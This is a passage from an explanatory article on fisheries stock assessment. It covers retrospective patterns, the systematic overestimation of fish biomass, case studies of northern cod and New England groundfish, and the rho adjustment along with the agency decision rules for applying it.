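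Reviews in 2024 showed that the new cod models still depend heavily on their data. Wiedenmann and colleagues found that the results for western Gulf of Maine cod in the latest years were extremely sensitive to length data from one survey in spring 2023. They recommended leaving those data out, which changed the estimates of SSB and fishing mortality but not the conclusion that the stock was overfished and overfishing was occurring.

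The model chosen for eastern Gulf of Maine cod left out the cod that lobster boats catch and discard. Estimates of these discards existed for only four years, and the reviewers thought they were probably too high. They chose the model without the discards but acknowledged that omitting a known source of mortality was a flaw. A longer series of estimates was in preparation. By contrast, Canada has since moved its assessment of cod on the Scotian Shelf and in the Bay of Fundy from virtual population analysis to WHAM so that it could include cod bycatch from the lobster fisheries (DFO 2026).

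### Pressure and incentives

Another possible explanation is that scientists may face pressure to choose settings that allow larger catches. People with a stake in the outcome do argue publicly about the settings. Fishermen's Voice's *Fishing Industry Leader* criticizes an assessment of Gulf of Maine cod over its assumptions about natural mortality, the boundaries of the stock and its rebuilding targets. Such criticism doesn't show that scientists gave way, and there is little direct evidence that pressure of this kind causes retrospective patterns.

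Optimism alone would not produce a retrospective pattern, because a constant error does not make the estimates shift. Pressure would have to act less directly, for example by keeping an old assumption in place after conditions had changed. It is also not always clear which model setting favors the fleet. In the 2021 projections for Gulf of Maine cod, fishing at the limit in 2022 would yield 821 tonnes with natural mortality (M) at 0.2 and 892 tonnes with the higher M. For 2024, the projected yield was 1,244 tonnes with M at 0.2 and 1,017 tonnes with the higher M.

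Peer review gives analysts a different incentive, which is to prefer models with a small rho, even though a smaller rho does not guarantee a more accurate estimate. According to Legault and colleagues, large positive values of rho were one reason reviewers rejected assessments of Atlantic mackerel, witch flounder, and Georges Bank cod and yellowtail flounder.

The evidence is better for incentives that distort the catch data. When one species has a low quota and another a high one, a crew can land more fish by recording the first as the second. The Working Group cites the "Codfather" case in New Bedford, Massachusetts, in which cod was recorded as haddock. Such fraud does cause missing catch, but one case does not show how much. Missing catch alone could explain the pattern in Gulf of Maine cod only if more than half of the cod caught since 2009 were absent from the records.

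## How common overestimation is and what it has done to fish stocks

Stocks with severe retrospective patterns, such as Gulf of Maine cod, attract the most study, so we need a much broader sample to find out how often assessments are too high. Edgar, Bates and colleagues, in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (2024), gathered 986 assessments of 230 stocks, including most of the world's largest fisheries. They used the latest assessment of each stock as the benchmark and compared the terminal-year estimate in each of the 756 older assessments with the benchmark's estimate for the same year.

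This is a historical comparison of published assessments, so changes in data and models contribute to the revisions along with the added years.

### Old estimates against new ones

Edgar and colleagues worked mainly with relative biomass, a stock's SSB divided by the highest SSB in its record. It averaged 11.5 percent higher in the older assessments than in the latest ones, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. Nearly all of the difference came from the estimates of current biomass rather than from changes to the historical maximum. Compared with the latest assessments, the older estimates were too high for 152 stocks (66 percent) and too low for 77.

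The average is small compared with the spread. Estimates of biomass for the same year typically changed by a factor of 1.40 between assessments, far more than the uncertainty ranges of individual models would suggest. Half of the older estimates of relative biomass fell outside a range of 0.90 to 1.32 times the latest figure. This range is skewed toward overestimates, since a proportionally symmetric range starting at 0.90 would end at 1.11. About 17 percent of the older estimates were more than 1.5 times the latest figure, and 8.5 percent were more than double.

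### Phantom recoveries

Edgar and colleagues classed a stock as overfished if its latest assessment put it below 40 percent of its historical maximum, and as collapsed if it was below 10 percent. By that definition, 93 stocks were overfished and 137 were healthy. Later assessments tended to lower the estimates for overfished stocks and raise those for healthy ones, so managers of healthy stocks had tended to receive estimates that were too low. According to a statistical model fitted to all the revisions, 14 years of hindsight halved the estimate for a stock at the collapse threshold and raised it by 23 percent for a stock at its historical maximum.

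For overfished stocks, the overestimation was concentrated in the last years of each assessment, which produced false trends. Suppose a stock has stayed at 20,000 tonnes for five years. The estimates for the first three years have settled near the right figure, but the last two are too high, so the assessment shows 20,000, 20,000, 20,000, 22,000 and 25,000 tonnes. The stock seems to be recovering. A few years later, the revised estimates no longer show this upturn, but they may show a new one in the most recent years. Edgar and colleagues call these upturns phantom recoveries. *Fisheries Research Overestimates Fish Stocks* (2024), from the German marine research center GEOMAR, gives the example of North Sea sole, which had phantom recoveries in 2018 and 2021, and attributes continued high catches to them.

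Overestimates also tended to be larger where the sea was warming quickly and smaller where the data series was long. Both associations lost statistical significance when the team left out all data after 2010, but the contrast between depleted and healthy stocks remained significant. Recent assessments showed no less bias than earlier ones.

The team then projected how the latest assessments would change after another ten years of similar revisions, adjusting each stock by its own past bias. The number of collapsed stocks rose from 13 to 24, and the number below 20 percent of the historical maximum rose from 41 to 53. The widely quoted 85 percent increase in collapsed stocks is therefore an increase of 11 stocks, and it holds only if future revisions resemble past ones.

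In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Froese and Pauly (2024) wrote that 29 percent of the stocks that FAO classes as "maximally sustainably fished" are really overfished. This looks like a misreading. The matching figure in the article is a 29 percent increase in the number of stocks below the 20 percent line, from 41 to 53.

Froese and Pauly also argue that overestimation occurs because standard models assume depleted stocks are more productive than they are. On this account, a model predicts that a depleted stock will rebound, and the rebound disappears from later estimates as surveys fail to find the extra fish. This fits Legault's finding that something must change partway through the record, because the faulty assumption would matter only once the stock became small. As evidence, Froese and Pauly cite a comparison across nearly 100 stocks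 in which a simple two-parameter model matched observed catches and biomass better than a widely used complex one. Edgar and colleagues did not compare types of model, so their data cannot confirm the explanation.

### Whether sorting creates the contrast

The contrast between overfished and healthy stocks may have a statistical explanation. Edgar and colleagues used the latest estimates both to sort the stocks and to judge the older estimates. A stock whose latest estimate is too low is more likely to be classed as overfished, and its older estimates will look too high by comparison.

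An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose every stock is truly at 0.40 of its maximum, and every assessment, old or new, gives either 0.32 or 0.50 with equal probability. The errors are independent and unbiased. The averages below are geometric, as in the study.

| Latest estimate | Group | Average older estimate | Apparent error in older estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | Overfished | 0.40 | 25% too high |
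| 0.50 | Healthy | 0.40 | 20% too low |

Sorting alone has produced overestimation in one group and underestimation in the other, but the two errors cancel when the groups are combined. Sorting therefore cannot explain the average overestimate of 11.5 percent or the 152 stocks with overestimates.

As a check, Edgar and colleagues identified overfished stocks by their status five years before the final year of the assessment, and the results changed little. Since estimates for earlier years are more settled, this makes it less likely that errors in the final year alone created the contrast. It does less to rule out longer-lasting errors. If the status five years earlier also came from the latest assessment, a wrong assumption or a run of poor surveys could still have lowered both the figure used for sorting and the benchmark. Sorting the stocks by a third assessment, separate from the old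 estimate and the benchmark, would be a cleaner test.

Sorting also affects the projection of collapsed stocks. In the invented example, a stock with a latest estimate of 0.32 appears to have a history of 25 percent overestimates. Correcting for that history lowers the estimate to 0.26, although the true figure is 0.40. This kind of double counting could account for some of the 11 additional collapsed stocks, but how many is unknown.

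### Whether the latest assessment is a fair benchmark

Steven Cadrin, a fisheries scientist at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, called the findings "invalid" in a New York Times article that West Hawaii Today reprinted as *Counting all the fish in the sea may be even trickier* (2024). One of his reasons was that the latest assessments may be as prone to error as the older ones.

Like Mohn's rho, the comparison does not strictly measure bias, because it does not show whether the revisions moved the estimates toward the truth or away from it. But if old and new assessments had only random errors of similar size, upward and downward revisions should be about equally common. If each stock were equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, 152 or more downward revisions out of 229 would occur less than once in a million tries. The real odds are less extreme because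 the stocks are not fully independent, since many share a region, a type of model or a team of scientists. A systematic cause still seems much more likely than chance.

Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington complained instead that many of the remedies the study recommends "are already in place". He said many managers look back at past estimates and correct for a tendency to count too many or too few fish. His objection concerns current practice more than the historical record, and the study's data end in 2018, so they offer little evidence about corrections adopted since. Boris Worm of Dalhousie University, who was not involved in the study, thought it broke new ground in revealing a bias toward optimism.

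The sample is also limited to well-documented stocks, mostly in wealthy countries. Hilborn pointed out that about half of the world's fish stocks have no assessment. *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing*, a sympathetic account from the Pew Charitable Trusts, which awarded fellowships to two of the study's authors, acknowledges that scientists have not agreed on how common bias is.

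### How overestimates reduce the catch

An overestimate at first gives the fleet more fish. If it persists, the stock shrinks, and eventually so does the catch. To see how far this can go, take a stock that would settle at 200,000 tonnes without fishing and grows each year by

growth = 0.4 × stock × (1 − stock / 200,000)

At 100,000 tonnes the stock grows by 20,000 tonnes a year, so a harvest rate of 20 percent keeps it steady. The table shows where stock and catch end up if managers aim for 20 percent every year but each assessment overestimates the stock by the same proportion.

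| Overestimate of biomass | Actual harvest rate | Stock settles at (tonnes) | Annual catch settles at (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| 25% | 25% | 75,000 | 18,750 |
| 64% | 32.8% | 36,000 | 11,800 |
| 100% | 40% | 0 | 0 |

If the stock is overestimated by 64 percent, the fleet catches 32,800 tonnes in the first year, but its annual catch eventually falls to 11,800 tonnes, well below the intended 20,000. The fleet still removes too large a share of the stock every year, so a low catch doesn't prove that a fleet is fishing lightly.

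### Northern cod

The best-known case is northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador. After an assessment in spring 1987, Canada set the 1988 catch limit at 266,000 tonnes. By autumn 1988 it was apparent that scientists had overestimated the stock. Early in 1989 they ran a new assessment with another year of data and a different calibration method, and the catch that matched the government's target fishing rate fell to 125,000 tonnes.

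A Government of Canada background paper explains that earlier assessments had underestimated fishing mortality, which made the northern cod stock seem to be growing faster than it was. Scientists revised the estimates for past years as well. *Northern Cod*, from the U.S. GLOBEC ocean research program, attributes the drop in the estimates between 1987 and 1989 to scientists lowering their view of the stock's whole rebuilding trajectory, rather than to a sudden loss of fish.

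One suspected cause of the error was an index based on commercial catch rates, the amount of fish that boats catch for a given effort. Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018), in *Uncertainty in stock assessment estimates for New England groundfish*, recount Walters and Maguire's 1996 explanation that catch rates rose while the stock was declining, so assessments that treated them as proportional to biomass came out too high. This is a change in the catchability of the fishing fleet rather than of a research survey. Boats can keep their catch rates up by improving their equipment or by moving to wherever fish remain. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* re-examines this explanation, on the grounds that the available data have not supported every supposed lesson of the collapse.

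According to Walters and Maguire, the overestimates led to catch limits that were too high and a fleet that grew larger than the stock could support. But faulty estimates explain only part of what followed. Canada set the 1989 limit at 235,000 tonnes, 88 percent above the figure in the new assessment, and the 1990 limit at 199,262 tonnes. By then the government had the lower estimate and chose to cut catches gradually.

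Canada closed the commercial cod fishery in 1992. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic (1996)* examined several cod stocks and found that fishing mortality was very high in the years before they collapsed. Fishing mortality rose as the populations shrank, and the paper concludes that this increase caused the declines. Fishing mortality rises when a catch limit falls more slowly than the stock, because the fleet takes a growing share of the remaining fish. Overfishing does not necessarily explain the slow recovery. Sustainable Fisheries UW, a website on fisheries science, notes that environmental factors may have slowed it. Canada has since reopened the fishery and later doubled its catch limit, a decision that remains controversial.

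### New England groundfish

New England has a fuller record, with repeated assessments of many stocks under one set of rules. In 2004 managers began a new plan to rebuild the region's groundfish, which are bottom-dwelling species such as cod, haddock and flounder. They expected most of the 14 stocks in the rebuilding program to recover by 2014. Nine had not recovered, and eight of those were still overfished.

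Wiedenmann and Jensen compared managers' targets for 2004 to 2014 with estimates from the latest assessments. The average catch was 29 percent below its target, but the average harvest rate was 151 percent above its target, or about two and a half times what managers intended. Boats had mostly obeyed the catch limits, but managers had set those limits assuming there were far more fish than the later assessments estimated.

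Estimates of terminal-year biomass were too high in 71 percent of cases, and on average they exceeded those from the latest assessment by 64 percent. In the assessments of 2002, 2005 and 2008, which determined the limits from 2004 to 2012, the estimates were 82 percent too high on average. These figures include the corrections for retrospective patterns that scientists had applied to some stocks, so the corrections were not enough to prevent overestimation.

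| Stock | Catch relative to target | Harvest rate relative to target | Average error in terminal-year biomass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georges Bank yellowtail flounder | 0.70 | 5.37 | +213% |
| Witch flounder | 0.60 | 3.58 | +149% |
| Gulf of Maine cod (M fixed at 0.2) | 0.82 | 4.78 | +101% |
| Georges Bank haddock | 0.37 | 0.95 | +36% |
| Pollock | 0.51 | 0.47 | −30% |
| Gulf of Maine haddock | 1.36 | 0.78 | −34% |

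The last two rows show that not every stock was overestimated. Pollock and Gulf of Maine haddock were more abundant than their assessments had indicated, and on average the fleet harvested both below the target rate.

Delay made matters worse, because managers set each catch limit two to five years after the last year of data and relied on projections of how the stock would develop in the meantime. To find the main source of error, Wiedenmann and Jensen reran the projections for nine stocks, replacing one assumption at a time with the updated figure. The starting number of fish was the largest source of error in 73 percent of cases. Forecasts of new year classes and of weight at each age were each the largest source in 13 percent.

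Mohn's rho would have been little help in predicting these errors, because across all the assessments it had no significant relationship with the size of the later revision. The 2008 assessment of Gulf of Maine cod had a rho of 0.2, but its biomass estimate later proved to be 293 percent too high. The 2002 assessment of southern New England yellowtail flounder had a rho of 1.02, and its estimate was only 22 percent too high.

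A safety margin did not solve the problem either. Wiedenmann and Jensen (2019) note that managers generally aimed for no more than 75 percent of the fishing mortality that would give the maximum sustainable yield. If harvest rates rise in proportion to the error, that margin covers an overestimate of up to a third. A 64 percent overestimate would put actual fishing mortality about 23 percent above the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield.

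The errors also cost the fishing industry money. Wiedenmann and Jensen calculated what the same nine stocks would have yielded if the fleet had hit its target harvest rates from 2004 onward. The total catch would have been 45 percent lower than the actual catch in 2004, and boats would have earned $54 million less that year. By 2007 the catch would have been 4 percent higher, and by 2014 it would have been 120 percent higher, worth an extra $87 million that year. Over the whole period the fleet would have earned $126 million more, but only $40 million more excluding Georges Bank haddock.

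Those calculations assume that the latest assessments are correct, so Cadrin's objection applies here too. They also depend on how many young fish the larger stocks would have produced. In 10 of the 14 stocks with suitable data, year classes since 2004 had been smaller than earlier ones, and in six they had averaged less than half the earlier size. Overfishing and environmental changes may each have contributed to that decline, but Wiedenmann and Jensen could not identify the cause.

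### The dispute over European catch advice

In Europe, the argument is about whether scientific advice itself contributes to overfishing. In *Systemic failure of European fisheries management*, Froese, Steiner and colleagues (2025) use the western Baltic Sea, where cod and herring have collapsed, as their main example. According to GEOMAR's summary of the case, *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025), ICES repeatedly predicted more fish for the coming year than there turned out to be. The European Commission often proposed catch limits above the ICES advice, and national ministers approved those limits or raised them further. Froese and colleagues call this an "overfishing ratchet". They want an institution as independent as a central bank to set catch limits that ministers cannot exceed.

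ICES replied in a letter to *Science* in July 2025. A longer rebuttal came from the Thünen Institute, a German government research body that belongs to the advisory system being criticized. In *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?* (2025), Zimmermann, Kraus and Kempf concede that the models tend to overestimate sustainable catches in the Baltic. They attribute this to warming, nutrient pollution and oxygen loss, which are changing the sea faster than models based on past conditions can account for. They deny that anyone inflated the forecasts on purpose and note that ICES has included corrections for systematic errors in its assessments since 2020.

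They also deny that the problem is general, citing a 2025 analysis of 63 stocks in which predicted spawning biomass differed from the figure observed a year later by an average of 3 percent. But the "observed" figure is itself an estimate, and one year leaves little time for new data to change it. Edgar and colleagues found that for depleted stocks the gap keeps widening over many years. And if the 3 percent averages positive and negative differences, large errors in individual stocks could cancel out.

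The two sides also quote very different figures for the state of European stocks. GEOMAR says that about 70 percent of commercially targeted stocks in northern EU waters are overfished, reduced in size or collapsed. Zimmermann and colleagues say that the share of overfished stocks in the EU's North Atlantic waters fell from nearly 75 percent in 2004 to almost 20 percent in 2023. Both could be roughly right, because the second figure counts only stocks under too much fishing pressure now, while the first includes stocks that remain small after earlier overfishing.

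Environmental groups have also criticized the advice. FishSec's *Addressing shortcomings in the current scientific advice* (2025) holds both ministers and the ICES approach responsible, and says that requests from fishery managers shape what ICES delivers. ClientEarth's *Follow-up letter to Commissioner Kadis on ICES scientific advice* (2025) urges the EU to set limits below the advised catch by default, and welcomes the commissioner's statement that the advice is a maximum, not a target. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, ministers had already set the limits for western Baltic cod below the advice from 2020 to 2023, after which the EU closed the targeted fishery.

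## Adjusting the estimate by its past error

Managers have to set a catch limit even when nobody knows why the estimates keep falling. One option is to assume that the latest estimate contains the usual error and to remove that error in advance. Fisheries scientists call this the rho adjustment:

adjusted SSB = SSB / (1 + rho)

The invented stock in the earlier example had a Mohn's rho of 0.26, so its first estimates averaged about 1.26 times the later ones. If the full model estimates SSB at 63,000 tonnes in 2025, dividing by 1.26 to offset this difference gives an adjusted estimate of 50,000 tonnes. At a harvest rate of 20 percent, the catch limit falls from 12,600 tonnes to 10,000.

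Fishing mortality (F) has its own rho, which is usually negative, so the adjustment raises F. An F of 0.20 with a rho of −0.20 becomes 0.25. According to the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (ASMFC), the Northeast Fisheries Science Center adjusts the terminal-year estimates of SSB and F to judge whether a stock is overfished. To project future catches, it adjusts the number of fish at each age at the start of the following year. It applies either the rho for SSB to every age or a separate rho to each age.

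The correction applies only to the end of the series, so it leaves a break. The full model estimated the invented stock's SSB at 60,000 tonnes in 2024 and 63,000 in 2025. Adjusting only the 2025 estimate, to 50,000 tonnes, turns an apparent rise into an apparent drop. Neither change reliably shows the trend, because later data will probably lower the 2024 estimate too. *Rose vs. Rho* describes the method as fast and easy to apply but considers this break a drawback.

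### When the adjustment improves the estimate

The adjusted figure is better than the original only if the retrospective pattern continues and the later estimates are closer to the truth, neither of which is guaranteed.

The five relative differences for the invented stock ranged from 0.20 to 0.30. If the next one is in the same range, later data will put SSB in 2025 between about 48,500 and 52,500 tonnes, and the adjusted figure of 50,000 will have been a good forecast. But patterns can change direction. ASMFC (2022) reported that the pattern for Atlantic striped bass had reversed since the previous full review of the assessment, with the model now overestimating SSB and underestimating F in the most recent peels. An adjustment based on the older rho would have raised the SSB estimate when it needed lowering. ASMFC (2024) found that the new direction had held for another two years. The pattern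 was moderate to low in both updates.

The Commission advises analysts to consider whether a pattern is likely to continue. This is more likely when there is evidence of a lasting cause, such as missing catch or a change in natural mortality (M) or survey catchability. Without such evidence, rho is a poor predictor of the next revision, as Wiedenmann and Jensen found in New England.

Even if the pattern continues, the adjusted figure is only a forecast of what the same model will estimate in a few years, not of the true biomass. Huynh and colleagues point out that changing a model to remove its retrospective pattern can raise or lower its biomass estimates, depending on which explanation the analyst builds in. The adjustment also doesn't correct the cause of the pattern. If M has risen, a model that assumes the old rate may also misjudge how much fishing the stock can support, even after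 the analyst lowers the biomass estimate.

### Who adjusts, and when

Chance alone can produce a nonzero rho, so fisheries bodies need a rule for when to act on it. Legault and colleagues explain that analysts at the Northeast Fisheries Science Center check whether the adjusted value of either SSB or F lies outside the 90 percent confidence interval of its terminal-year estimate. If so, they class the pattern as strong and use the adjusted values for both stock status and catch advice.

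Suppose the interval for the invented stock runs from 52,000 to 76,000 tonnes. The adjusted estimate of 50,000 tonnes is outside it, so the catch limit falls to 10,000 tonnes. If the interval runs from 45,000 to 88,000 tonnes, the limit stays at 12,600 tonnes, and rho would have to exceed 0.40 to trigger a correction. Analysts therefore leave larger patterns uncorrected when the assessment is less certain. The Commission notes that the usual estimates of the chance of overfishing include uncertainty within the model but not uncertainty from the retrospective pattern. The width of the interval also depends on how analysts calculate it, so an adjusted value can be outside the interval under one method and inside it under another.

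As the patterns persisted, the number of Northeast groundfish stocks with an adjustment rose from two to seven in the 2015 assessment updates (ASMFC 2025). The count excludes Georges Bank cod, which had an adjustment in its previous assessment but whose model was not approved in 2015.

ICES held a workshop, WKFORBIAS, in November 2019 at the Center's laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to develop its own guidelines. The workshop's aims, listed in ICES's announcement, *Workshop on catch forecasts from biased assessments*, included methods of correction and guidelines on when an assessment with a retrospective pattern is still acceptable. The workshop recommended a decision tree for stocks with strong patterns, and one of the tree's possible outcomes is that analysts stop using the model.

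That outcome is possible because ICES sorts stocks into categories by the evidence available. A Category 1 stock has a full assessment and forecast, while advice for a Category 3 stock follows trends in surveys or catch rates. ICES's *Interbenchmark protocol on Faroese demersal stocks (IBPFAR 2022)* (2022) applies the workshop's criteria to three stocks around the Faroe Islands. If the retrospective estimates fall outside the 95 percent confidence interval of the latest assessment and rho is outside the guidelines, analysts are to use a Category 3 method instead.

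In 2020 an ICES working group rejected the assessment of southern hake, a stock off Spain and Portugal, partly because the group had no clear guidelines on how to adjust a forecast when using the WKFORBIAS tree. It moved the stock from Category 1 to Category 3 as an interim solution. The new advice followed the "2 over 3" rule, which compares the average of the last two years of an abundance index with the average of the three years before.

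The Commission manages fisheries along the US Atlantic coast. It wrote a procedure of its own after the guidelines of the Center and ICES led to opposite advice on whether to adjust some of its recent assessments. The decision tree, dated January 2024, has five questions:

1. Is rho outside the rule-of-thumb bounds, and is the adjusted value outside the 90 percent confidence interval? If both are true, analysts adjust.
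2. Do most of the recent peels fall outside the current model's confidence interval, or does the terminal-year estimate from the previous assessment? If neither does, and the answer to both parts of question 1 was also no, no adjustment is necessary.
3. Is the model overestimating biomass or underestimating F? If not, an adjustment may be unnecessary.
4. Do other considerations matter, such as the species' life history or the risk of overfishing? If not, the Commission recommends an adjustment but lets the analysts decide.
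5. If the adjustment would change the stock's official status, would the new status conflict with other evidence? If not, analysts adjust.

"Most of the recent peels" means three of the last five for long-lived species and two of the last three for short-lived ones.

One of the Commission's worked examples is Species B, an unnamed species that lives up to nine years. Rho is 0.22 for spawning stock and −0.19 for F, both within the bounds for short-lived species. However, the adjusted values are outside the 90 percent intervals, so the answers to question 1 are mixed. All the recent peels for spawning stock and F are inside the confidence intervals, as are the estimates from the previous assessment. The retrospective pattern is in the worrying direction, so the analysts move on to question 4.

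One reason for caution is that the latest assessment shows two unusually large year classes shortly before the terminal year, and hence a steep rise in biomass. The previous assessment ended the same way, and later data lowered its high estimates. The fleet mostly catches fish aged two to four, so the next three years of quotas depend heavily on those uncertain year classes. The adjustment would not change the stock's official status, and the decision tree ends with a recommendation to apply it.

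Species B shows how the older rules could conflict. The analysts would adjust the estimate under the Center's test, because the adjusted values are outside the 90 percent intervals. They would accept the assessment as it stands under the criteria that ICES used for the Faroese stocks, because the peels are inside the intervals and rho is within bounds.

The Commission's tree still leaves much to judgment. Its other example, Species A, is the long-lived species described earlier. Its rho for SSB is 0.203, above the upper bound of 0.20 for long-lived species, but the worked example treats it as within bounds. The analysts reach question 3 only because one estimate from the previous assessment lies slightly outside the current interval. They find no special considerations at question 4, so the Commission recommends an adjustment but leaves the choice to them. Much of the case against adjusting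 is biological. The fleet mainly catches older fish, so errors in the newest year classes have less effect on short-term catches.

### Treating overestimates as more serious

Question 3 makes the procedure one-sided by design. Analysts continue toward an adjustment if the model tends to overestimate biomass, but they may leave the estimate unchanged if the model tends to underestimate it, even though the formula works in both directions.

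The rho adjustment can also raise an estimate, as it would have for southern hake. ICES's *Southern Hake Retrospective Analysis* (2020) gives a negative rho for SSB in four successive years, meaning that later data kept raising the estimates. The last column of the table shows how much the adjustment would have added.

| Assessment | Rho for SSB | Effect of adjustment on the SSB estimate |
|---|---|---|
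| 2017 | −0.28 | +39% |
| 2018 | −0.30 | +43% |
| 2019 | −0.45 | +82% |
| 2020 | −0.56 | +127% |

Under a simple harvest rule, the 2020 adjustment would have more than doubled the catch limit based on a model that scientists no longer trusted. Boats had already caught 12,861 tonnes in 2019, 39 percent more than the limit of 9,258 tonnes. If the pattern then reversed, as it did for striped bass, managers would have raised the limit just as the model began to overestimate the stock.

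Upward adjustments are also larger than downward ones for a rho of the same size, which adds to the danger. A rho of 0.56 lowers the estimate by 36 percent, while a rho of −0.56 raises it by 127 percent. As rho approaches −1, the adjusted estimate grows without limit.

A negative rho does not reliably indicate that a stock is doing well. Huynh and colleagues note that haddock had increased greatly in recent years in the Gulf of Maine and on Georges Bank, yet the two assessments had retrospective patterns in opposite directions. They describe upward adjustments as potentially high-risk, but add that refusing to make them can be too cautious and that simulation can help show when it is.

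Correcting only downward biases the estimate low, even for a stock with no systematic error. Suppose an assessment correctly estimates biomass at 100,000 tonnes, and chance produces a rho of 0.25 half the time and −0.20 the other half. If analysts always adjust, the estimate is either 80,000 or 125,000 tonnes. If they adjust only downward, it is either 80,000 or 100,000, an average of 90,000. The stock then has an average safety margin of 10 percent, and the fleet gives up that share of its catch. Requiring the adjusted value to fall outside a confidence interval makes these unneeded adjustments rarer. The remaining bias is easier to defend if the stock is already depleted, because an overestimate does the most harm then.

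### Testing the adjustment on past assessments

In *Retrospective forecasting*, Brooks and Legault tested the adjustment on 12 New England groundfish stocks. They ran virtual population analyses without the last one to seven years of data, projected each stock forward, and compared the projections with an assessment that used all the data. The main source of error was the estimated number of fish at each age at the start of the projection, which is what the Center adjusts. Beyond three years, errors in recruitment mattered more, because by then the projected stock consisted largely of year classes that the projection had generated.

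Brooks and Legault tried several versions of the adjustment, and a substantial error remained after each. The projections generally overestimated both SSB and catch, and the error was nearly always larger for catch. A manager who relied on the adjusted projections could therefore still have set limits that were too high. Brooks and Legault concluded that scientists should tell managers the direction and size of the remaining error, and that both groups should develop more robust harvest control rules.

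Unlike a simulation, this test has the same limitation as rho, because its benchmark is another estimate from the same type of model.

### Testing it on simulated cod

Huynh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that adjusting biomass with Mohn's rho can improve management, including a 2014 paper by Deroba. Their own study used closed-loop simulation, in which a computer repeatedly assesses a simulated stock, sets a catch limit and simulates the fishing. An error in one assessment therefore affects the stock that the next one estimates.

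For Gulf of Maine cod, they treated each of the three explanations described earlier (missing catch, higher natural mortality, and both together) as true in turn and compared five ways of setting the catch limit. Four used one of the two official assessment models, with or without the rho adjustment. One model fixes natural mortality (M) at 0.2, and the other has it rising to 0.4. The fifth method averaged the unadjusted limits from the two models. Every three years, the simulation ran a new assessment, recalculated rho, and set a catch limit that held until the next assessment. Each combination of explanation and method was run 100 times for 50 years, with random variation in recruitment and in the data.

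Huynh and colleagues defined overfishing as fishing mortality above the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield. The biomass benchmark in the table is half the SSB that would support that yield.

| Basis of the catch limit | If catch is missing | If M has risen, with or without missing catch |
|---|---|---|
| M at 0.2, unadjusted | Frequent overfishing | Stock crashes |
| M at 0.2, adjusted | Less overfishing, but still frequent | No crash, but overfishing more often than not |
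| Rising M, unadjusted | Stock recovers past the benchmark | Stock crashes, though less readily if catch is also missing |
| Rising M, adjusted | Stock recovers past the benchmark | No crash, but overfishing more often than not |
| Average of the unadjusted limits | Between the two unadjusted models | Stock stays below the benchmark, with crashes |

The adjustment mattered most if natural mortality had risen, because it prevented the stock from crashing. It did not reduce the catch enough to end overfishing. Recovery was possible in every scenario. A comparison run assumed perfect knowledge of the stock and set fishing mortality at 75 percent of the level for maximum sustainable yield. In that run, overfishing almost never occurred and spawning stock biomass rose above its target.

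Part of the remaining problem was the fishing target. The rule aimed for 75 percent of a standard reference rate, or an F of about 0.13 for both assessment models. In the scenario where higher natural mortality was the only cause, the maximum sustainable F was 0.11, so managers would have aimed too high even with a perfect estimate of biomass. In the scenario with both causes, the maximum was 0.15, so the target was low enough and the overfishing must have come from errors in the biomass estimates. Huynh and colleagues conclude that cod would need lower fishing targets as well as the adjustment.

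The model with the more accurate assumption did not always lead to the better result. When missing catch was the true cause, M had stayed at 0.2, but the stock recovered only under the model that wrongly assumed M had risen. Adjusting that model reduced F sooner but made overfishing slightly more likely over the whole 50 years, probably because its rho turned negative as the stock grew and the adjustment began to raise the catch limit.

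The study also doesn't show that the adjusted estimates were more accurate. Huynh and colleagues judged each method by what happened to the stock and the catch, and almost any large enough cut would have helped cod that the fleet was overfishing. Avoiding a crash may still be reason enough for a manager to adjust the estimate.

### Where the adjustment mostly costs catch

The adjustment mattered less for New England pollock. The uncertainty there was how well surveys catch the oldest and largest fish, which can outswim the trawl. One official model assumes the survey is half as likely to catch these fish as younger ones, and the other assumes it catches both equally well. Huynh and colleagues again simulated three possible truths, including one in which the survey caught very few old fish.

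Pollock biomass stayed high in all three scenarios, with or without the adjustment. The adjustment reduced overfishing in almost all cases. But the stock was likely to remain above the benchmark even without it, so the main effect was a smaller catch in the first ten years.

The fishing targets help explain the contrast with cod. For pollock, the rule aimed for an F of about 0.27 or 0.28, while the maximum sustainable F was between 0.41 and 0.44. If F rises in proportion to the error, an assessment could overestimate biomass by nearly half before overfishing began. The pollock scenarios also differed less in stock productivity, with the largest estimate of maximum sustainable yield 1.5 times the smallest, compared with 14 times for cod.

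Averaging the catch limits from the two models gave middling results for pollock too. Both models were wrong to some degree in every scenario, so averaging could not be relied on to cancel their errors. For cod, averaging did worse than the rho adjustment, and it could not prevent a crash when both unadjusted limits were far too high.

### What managers can learn while adjusting

A manager who adjusts the estimate can still look for the cause. Huynh and colleagues tested whether future data could show which of their scenarios was true. They used a statistical classifier to try to identify the scenario behind each set of simulated data, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The classifier used rho and the share of mature fish in survey samples. They included the share of mature fish because persistently high natural mortality leaves few old fish even after catches fall.

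For cod, the classifier was right in 50 to 80 percent of cases if managers used either adjusted model or the unadjusted model with rising M. With the other two methods, it was often right less than half the time. It was fairly good at telling missing catch from higher natural mortality, but poor at telling higher mortality alone from the two combined. For pollock, it often did little better than guessing. Even a clear result would only show which of the chosen scenarios fits best, and the true cause might not be among them.

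Abandoning the assessment, as ICES did for southern hake, also has risks. Legault and colleagues simulated stocks in which missing catch or rising M had caused a strong retrospective pattern. They compared an adjusted age-based assessment with 12 simpler methods, mostly based on survey trends, over 40 years of management with catch limits changed every two years. No method was best in every scenario, but the adjusted assessment did better than several of the simpler methods, some of which consistently led to frequent, severe overfishing and small stocks. A survey-based rule does not depend on the failed model, but it can still set the catch limit too high when a stock is losing more fish than anyone has recorded.

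## Changing the model or the catch rule instead

The rho adjustment rescales the latest estimate but keeps both the model that produced the error and the rule that turns the estimate into a catch limit. Scientists and managers can instead change the model or the rule, or stop using the assessment.

### Averaging models that no longer show the pattern

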